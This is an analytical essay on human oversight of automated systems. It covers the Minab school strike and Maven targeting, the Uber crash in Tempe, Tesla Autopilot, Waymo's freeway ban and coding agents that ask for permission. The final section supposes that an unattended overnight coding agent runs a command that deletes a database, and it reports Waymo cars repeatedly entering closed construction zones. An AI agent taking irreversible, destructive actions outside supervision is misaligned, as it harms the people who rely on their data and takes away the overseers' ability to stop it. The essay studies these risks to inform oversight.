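The military reportedly used images of the site that were seven years old. If so, they were taken in about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years. Reviewers may therefore have had an image that showed the wall, alongside a label that led them to expect a naval facility. Closer study of the old images would have helped, as would newer ones.

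Three sources told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The investigation drew on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Staff prepared lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general,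 said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he had no published findings to base this on.

Nobody has publicly established whether Central Command ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If the command did order it, the vetting failed to detect the school, even though the school had a website.

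Lack of time is a weak excuse for failing to check a fixed target like this one. If checking a site against a recent satellite image and the public internet took an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one working week. The compound had probably been on a target list for years. Maven may have shortened the final preparation to minutes, but the military could have spent the preceding months checking its records.

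### Old data or too much trust in Maven?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human error had caused the strike. They said analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have prevented it. Bloomberg's sources later put more emphasis on the software's role, saying that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

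The two accounts are compatible. People left a false label in the database, Maven recommended the site, and other people may have taken the recommendation as evidence that somebody had checked it, which would be automation bias. Bloomberg's account probably deserves somewhat more weight because its sources took part in the review, but they too spoke anonymously, and people inside an institution may prefer to blame its software.

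It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The site was already in the military's records, and a slower planning team working from the same false label might well have chosen it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered part of Maven. To measure the software's influence, investigators would need to know how many of its recommendations staff rejected that day and how long they spent reviewing each one.

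The Pentagon's unpublished investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven could have contributed without malfunctioning, because a program that correctly ranks a list of military sites will still recommend a school if the list labels the school a military site. This doesn't settle whether Palantir and the Pentagon should have designed the system to withhold recommendations based on old records.

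Albergotti claims that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing each target with current maps and websites to find reasons to remove it. Maven was instead helping staff find and rank sites to attack. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could help, provided the checking software uses sources other than the target database.

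The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released the findings (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

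In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The damage indicated that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. The mission considered the failure to update the records and confirm the target worse than negligence. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that US forces acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

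### Why more reviewers might not have helped

An officer who checks a target may see only the same database entry and old image that led to the recommendation. If the entry is wrong, even a careful officer will make the same mistake as the software.

Let *s* be the share of false entries that contain some visible clue to the error, such as a wall in the photograph. Suppose that each reviewer misses a visible clue with probability *m*, and that *n* reviewers work independently. The share of false entries that all of them approve is

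(1 − *s*) + *s*·*m*ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the military adds reviewers, but the first does not change. The results below use invented figures of *s* = 30% and *m* = 20%.

| Reviewers who see only the record | False entries they all approve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 70.2% |
| Any number | at least 70% |

The military can reduce the first term only by giving reviewers new information. An analyst with the 2019 note, a recent photograph or a search engine could have detected the school, and a civilian-harm specialist whose job was to ask who used the building might have too. The reviewers lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Without it, even a sincere approval might add no more protection than the insurance doctors' batch signatures.

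The model leaves out the age of the record, which a reviewer can usually see. If the record is old, the reviewer can tell that nobody has recently confirmed what the site is used for, though not that it is now a school. This is why the alerts that CNN's sources described were useful. A rule that blocked approval until someone had renewed an expired entry would have forced a new check. It would also have delayed many legitimate strikes if much of the database was out of date, and commanders would have been tempted to renew entries without checking them.

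### Lavender and the early use of Maven

The best-known report of rushed target approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that its users said was for identifying people. Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. An internal check of a sample had already found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

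Confirming that a target is male catches a mistake only if the person is a woman, so it misses a man who has the same name as a militant or has been given a militant's old phone. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender's output was a prediction about a person, whereas the false information at Minab was a label that people had left in a database.

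*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an earlier use of Maven in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was inside.

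Shabibi also examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had made strikes safer. These findings fairly challenge the claim that AI targeting protects civilians, but they are much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from that of looser rules or a more intense campaign.

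### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have long worried that when a machine kills the wrong person, nobody can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) began with the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and influence it. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote. The manufacturer did not choose those rules and the operator can't foresee their results, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*.

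Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. It could be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target, or the commander, who deployed the weapon but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since no one could justly be held responsible for what the weapons did.

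One objection is that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible if it bites someone. Sparrow replied that the more independently a weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander for a particular choice. But the commander still seems blameworthy for using a weapon that was too unpredictable to use, even without knowing whom it would kill. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design.

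The danger of old target records was well known before the Minab strike, so the case does not fit Matthias's description, which concerned behaviour that people could not foresee. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database. If CNN's sources are right, warnings also appeared on the screens of people preparing targets. Commanders had the authority to order a check. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

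The UN mission's finding of recklessness is even stronger evidence against a responsibility gap, because people can be reckless only about a risk they know about. The harder problem at Minab is that many people share responsibility. Somebody failed to connect the analyst's tool to the database, somebody cut the civilian-harm team, and somebody decided that the alerts could wait. Each of them could say that another step should have caught the error, and the public can't judge these excuses without the unpublished findings. If the Pentagon punishes only a junior reviewer who had nothing but the false record, it will make that person a moral crumple zone.

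A true responsibility gap could still occur if software assigned the labels. A model that had passed every reasonable test might infer from thousands of signals that a building is a barracks, without anyone being able to tell why. If the model was wrong, the error might be nobody's fault. But some errors by careful human analysts are also nobody's fault, and armies already investigate, compensate victims and change their procedures after accidents for which nobody deserves punishment.

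### Meaningful human control

Since about 2013, campaigners and diplomats have asked for *meaningful human control* over weapons, partly because a person who presses a button may control very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the term by proposing two conditions.

- *Tracking* requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If planners want to spare schools, the system's choice of targets has to change when a building becomes a school.
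- *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The "system" here includes people and procedures as well as software, and at Minab it failed the tracking condition. The building had been a school for years and American planners say they never target civilians, yet it stayed on the target list. Tracing is harder to judge while the findings are secret, but senior officers presumably understood how Central Command selected targets and knew they would answer for the results. So some people may be responsible for the strike even though the military lacked meaningful control over it.

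This account explains why a commander's approval was not enough. It also implies that an autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack, if the weapon responded reliably to the right facts and somebody understood it well enough to answer for it. Many campaigners would dislike that implication.

Critics can reasonably object that the tracking condition is vague. People in a military have different reasons, and a commander who wants to destroy as many targets as possible on the first day may give less weight to verification than a lawyer does. The condition also needs a standard of reliability, because every army will make some mistaken strikes, and each one looks like a tracking failure afterwards.

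A test before the war could have made the condition more precise. The military could have put schools and clinics on a practice target list under old military labels and counted how many reached the commander. This would have resembled the planted anomalies that the EDPS recommends for testing other overseers, without endangering anyone in the buildings. If most of the planted schools had got through, adding another signature at the end would have been a poor remedy.

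### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

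The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the legal status of the text. The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Rules with a similar definition would not apply to Maven, because it recommends targets and a commander approves them. To cover a strike like the one on Minab, the text would also have to regulate software that advises people and specify what they must check before approving a target.

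## Cars that drive themselves under supervision and without it

The driver of a self-driving test car is on the loop, watching the software and ready to take over, because the car keeps moving while the driver decides what to do. A commander, by contrast, has to approve a target before anyone fires. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is fully automated. Companies have run both kinds of car on public roads, and police record many of the crashes that ordinary drivers have, so we can compare a supervised machine, an unsupervised machine and a person working alone.

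### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had fitted the car with experimental software and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency.

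The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and camera footage. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
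| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, labels her "other" and predicts she will stay still | |
| 4.2 | New label: vehicle, staying still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | New label: bicycle, staying still | |
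| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second pause in braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | |
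| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software never identified her as someone walking across the road. It could recognise pedestrians but did not allow for them crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's label, it also discarded the object's earlier positions. Each time it relabelled Herzberg, it had no record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stand still or travel along her lane.

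Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because the software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and they did not want the car to brake violently in response. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After it, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding a set limit of 0.71 g, not merely to make the collision less severe. If the car had braked at that limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

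### Was there time to react?

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 12 feet in that time. In a laboratory, people need about 0.2 seconds to press a button when an expected light comes on. Drivers take longer to brake for something unexpected, typically about 1.25 seconds according to Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000). The car then needed another 2.1 seconds to stop, so a driver who waited for the alert could not have prevented the crash.

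Secondary accounts get some of these details wrong. Chiodo and colleagues write that the software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and began evasive action. According to the NTSB's data, the software planned at that point to steer around an unknown object, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues also leave out the pause in braking, which explains why the alert came so late. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, says the car never alerted the backup driver, and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

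But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, with or without an alert. The street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding.

That estimate looks cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact, and a braking car covers less ground in a given time than one travelling at constant speed. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, a car stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds without braking. At this car's 44 mph and 0.92 g, that is about 1.1 seconds. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, so an attentive operator would have had about 2.8 seconds from then to start braking, or slightly less because brakes take a moment to reach full force. That is more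 than twice the typical reaction time.

The Volvo's own safety equipment might have prevented the crash too. The car came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, partly because its radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, it would have avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, a standard Volvo also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

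### Uber's safety practices

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. The company said a new tablet had made the recording simple enough, and the change allowed it to run more cars. But the operator no longer had a colleague in the car who could spot a hazard or object if the operator used a phone.

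Operators had to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The rules banned phones, and each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber knew that operators broke the phone ban, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

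During the final trip Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the stretch of road where the car later crashed. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a performance award. Each uneventful trip probably made watching the road seem less necessary. The NTSB calls this effect "automation complacency", and notes that people become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

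Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its software made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, although operators were trained to expect them and met them routinely. Uber was therefore relying on operators to handle a situation it knew was common. After the crash, it went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that warns operators when they look away for several seconds. It resumed testing with these changes nine months after Herzberg's death, so both were feasible.

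The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. The site had signs against crossing, but it also had a brick path across the central reservation that looked like a walkway. The city later replaced the path with rocks.

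### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband within eleven days, on terms that neither side disclosed, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018).

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case for further review.

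In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that "the defendant had one job and one job only."

The parties also disagreed about what Vasquez was looking at. Records show that her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging app on her company phone while the programme played on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat. The camera did not show which device she was watching. If it was the work app, Uber was more to blame,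 though she still wasn't watching the road.

Chiodo and colleagues write that Vasquez bore both criminal and civil liability, and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. This overlooks Uber's settlement, though a private payment does not establish what a company did wrong, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from well-known accidents and their press coverage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, leaving the pilots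 to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases, much of the blame went to the people at the controls.

Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in Elish's words, quoted in John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones*. Naughton applies the term to Vasquez. It fits the outcome of her case, because the criminal courts punished an hourly worker and not the company that had removed her colleague, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and rarely checked its camera recordings.

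One objection is that Vasquez did have control, since she had a working brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. Bainbridge's point about vigilance concerned motivated people whose attention fades, but Vasquez had spent a third of the trip looking at something else. Chiodo and colleagues oppose making scapegoats of operators but make an exception for serious negligence, which they say designers still have to guard against.

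The objection shows that Vasquez was partly to blame, but blame is not a fixed quantity, and her share does not reduce Uber's. A company that knows some operators use phones, and can detect it, is responsible for not checking. Even a more careful operator would have had lapses over months of night shifts, and the car offered almost no protection during them. The case is best described as a partial moral crumple zone, because Vasquez deserved some of the blame but received nearly all of the punishment.

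### Tesla and the Benavides verdict

Tesla sells the public a driver assistance feature called Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. The driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. The driver is on the loop, as Vasquez was, but has not had the three weeks of training she received.

In cars sold around 2019, Autopilot checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it showed a message, then sounded warnings, and eventually became unavailable for the rest of the trip. This check could not detect whether a driver holding the wheel was looking at the floor. Tesla later added checks with a camera inside the car. The NTSB had asked six manufacturers in 2017 to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, killing the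 Tesla's driver.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing near the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and Tesla argued that this made the crash entirely his fault.

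In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded about $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and a further $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The law firm WSHB, which defends companies in such cases, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The jury could divide the fault between a careless driver and a badly designed product because it was hearing a civil claim against the manufacturer. Criminal cases have tended to focus on the driver. Prosecutors charged a California motorist with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after his Tesla ran a red light on Autopilot and two people died, according to Newsday.

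The judge refused to overturn the Benavides verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave badly even when a crash is mostly someone else's fault. The foundation separately argues that Tesla did not behave badly enough to justify $200 million in punitive damages.

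The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July supporting Tesla's appeal, objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Manufacturers need to know in advance what the law requires. But if they only had to match one another, and every company monitored drivers poorly, none would have a legal reason to improve.

Under pressure from regulators, Tesla recalled about two million US cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has since expanded a separate investigation into how Tesla's more advanced system performs in poor visibility. According to the trade site Electrek, the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles and is one step short of a forced recall. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such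 systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in cars with no driver but employs people who help the cars remotely. Its 2024 post *Fleet response* compares this to phoning a friend. When a car meets an unclear situation, such as an ambiguous road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers it or suggests a path. The software uses the answer as one input and still controls the driving. The remote worker does not steer or brake, and could not prevent a collision two seconds away.

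The cars therefore operate without human involvement most of the time, with a person in the loop for an occasional question. Some hospitals use a similar selective review for doubtful scans, and it has the same weakness. If a car's software fails to detect that it can't handle a situation, it won't send a request for help.

Remote workers' answers to the cars can also be wrong or late. Brad Templeton described in Forbes in 2024 how a remote worker mistakenly told a Waymo to proceed at a red light, and an approaching moped rider fell. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars blocked junctions.

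### The 82% figure

According to Waymo's latest safety comparison, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported the comparison in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, explained how the company makes such comparisons. For Waymo's rate, they counted every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven. For the human rate, they took police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas and adjusted for where Waymo's cars did most of their driving. They also raised the human rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32%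 of the total.

The last adjustment does not account for most of the difference. If the 82% reduction includes the full 32% correction, the human rate without it would be 0.68 times as high. Waymo's rate would then be 0.18/0.68, or about 26%, of the human rate, which is still a 74% reduction.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or using a phone, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive person in a new car must be smaller, so a careful driver can't use the figure to work out how much safer they would be in a Waymo. Including drunk and distracted drivers is fair, since they are on the road and a robotaxi may replace some of their trips.

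There is much less evidence about deaths, because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has only now driven about that far, and a fleet that has been involved in any fatal crashes needs to drive further. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although it has to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check its count.

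### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Highway 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

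California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other areas where its cars used freeways, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was its second freeway pause of the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the California ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, but that the cars still run on city streets. By 30 November, Waymo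 had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The ban and the 82% figure are compatible. A car that enters a work zone and hits nobody endangers road workers but doesn't add to a count of injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues' earlier comparison also covered ordinary streets but not freeways. The DMV was right to act on near misses, because waiting for enough freeway injuries to calculate a rate would have meant letting road workers get hurt.

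### What changes without a driver

When a driverless car hits somebody, there is no operator nearby to blame. Responsibility moves to the company that designed, tested and deployed the car, which is also best able to fix it. This seems fairer than what happened in Tempe. It also gives the company much less reason to leave a known fault for a person to handle. The company could still try to blame a remote worker who gave a bad answer, but that worker, with a few camera images and a queue of other cars, would have even less control than Vasquez.

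Moving responsibility to a company works only if outsiders can find out what happened. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Vasquez could give her own account of the Tempe crash, but when no one is in the driver's seat, the public depends much more on the company's records.

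Driverless cars that run the same software also share its faults. Three Waymos misread a construction sign at the same closure, and every other car with that software might do so too. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers on average and still carry a risk that a bad update causes many at once. Shared software makes these faults easier to correct than human habits such as texting at the wheel. The DMV could take a whole fleet off the freeways with one order, and Waymo can send a repair to all its cars.

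Waymo's passengers choose to ride in a self-driving car, but pedestrians, cyclists and road workers don't choose to share the road with one, and neither did Herzberg. Individual consent can't be the only test, because nobody agrees to share the road with tired or drunk drivers either. But ordinary drivers impose risks on one another and all benefit from driving, whereas a company testing cars in a city keeps most of the profit and shares the risk with everyone. Public authorities have to consent on residents' behalf, which requires careful scrutiny of the tests. Arizona had no process for reviewing and approving such tests when Herzberg died, while California required permits that its DMV could restrict.

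### Can partial supervision be worse than either alternative?

A supervised car can be more dangerous than an ordinary one if the software makes many mistakes and the person misses too many of them. If the software makes *p* errors per million miles that would injure someone without intervention, and the supervisor misses a share *m* of them, the injury rate is *p*·*m* per million miles. The figures below are invented.

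| Arrangement | Dangerous errors, *p* | Share missed, *m* | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | – | – | 2 |
| Early software, alert supervisor | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Better software, complacent supervisor | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Driverless software | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

The software in the third row is four times as good as in the second, but the car is more dangerous because the supervisor has stopped paying attention. This car is also more dangerous than an ordinary one. The middle stage of development can therefore be the most dangerous, because the software works well enough that people relax before it can drive safely without supervision.

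If the software is the same either way, a supervisor who catches half of its errors is better than none, unless they also cause crashes by intervening wrongly. In practice, the software is seldom the same. Uber could put software on the road that paused for a second in an emergency because the company expected Vasquez to brake. It could not sensibly have sent that car out empty. Arizona also relied on the person in the car. An order issued that month required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the vehicles could bring themselves to a safe stop if the system failed, but required no such statement if a person sat inside. Because Vasquez was there, Uber and the state accepted a lower standard for the car, and she could not fully make up for it.

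This doesn't rule out supervised testing. Developers need to find faults before they remove the driver, and two trained people working short shifts with a gaze monitor can probably supervise a car tolerably well. Supervision is much weaker when it's left to car owners, who get no training, have no colleague beside them and may have bought the feature in order to relax. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that such partial automation prevents crashes.

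Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, so the person drives and the system monitors. Drivers stay alert because they have something to do, and boredom doesn't affect the system's monitoring. The Volvo in Tempe worked this way when Vasquez drove it herself, but not when she switched on Uber's software.

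## Software agents that ask for permission

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on files, accounts or other people along the way. A coding agent writes and runs software. Uber decided how Vasquez would supervise its test car, but a programmer who uses a coding agent can change how they supervise it in the middle of a job. They can approve every command, watch the agent and interrupt it, or leave it running overnight and read the result in the morning.

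### From approving each step to reading a report

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. A language model reads the request and outputs an action, such as opening a file. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model outputs the next action. The agent might search the code, change a file, run tests, read the error message and change another file. This cycle continues until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

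An agent pauses its cycle each time it asks for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent used to require approval by default for every file change and every command it typed. Between approvals, such an agent does little more than read files and work out its next step. The user is in the loop for each change but can't leave the agent to work unattended.

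Users can tell the agent to stop asking permission for certain commands, or for any. They are then on the loop, watching the agent's output and ready to interrupt. Eventually they may stop watching and read only the final report. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three finished code changes to review.

A programmer who checks those changes in the morning is still in the loop for one decision, whether to add them to the product. But the commands the agent ran overnight have already taken effect. If one of them deleted a database, rejecting the new code won't restore the data.

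Such long runs were rare in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, although that duration had nearly doubled in three months.

### A catalogue of 695 incidents

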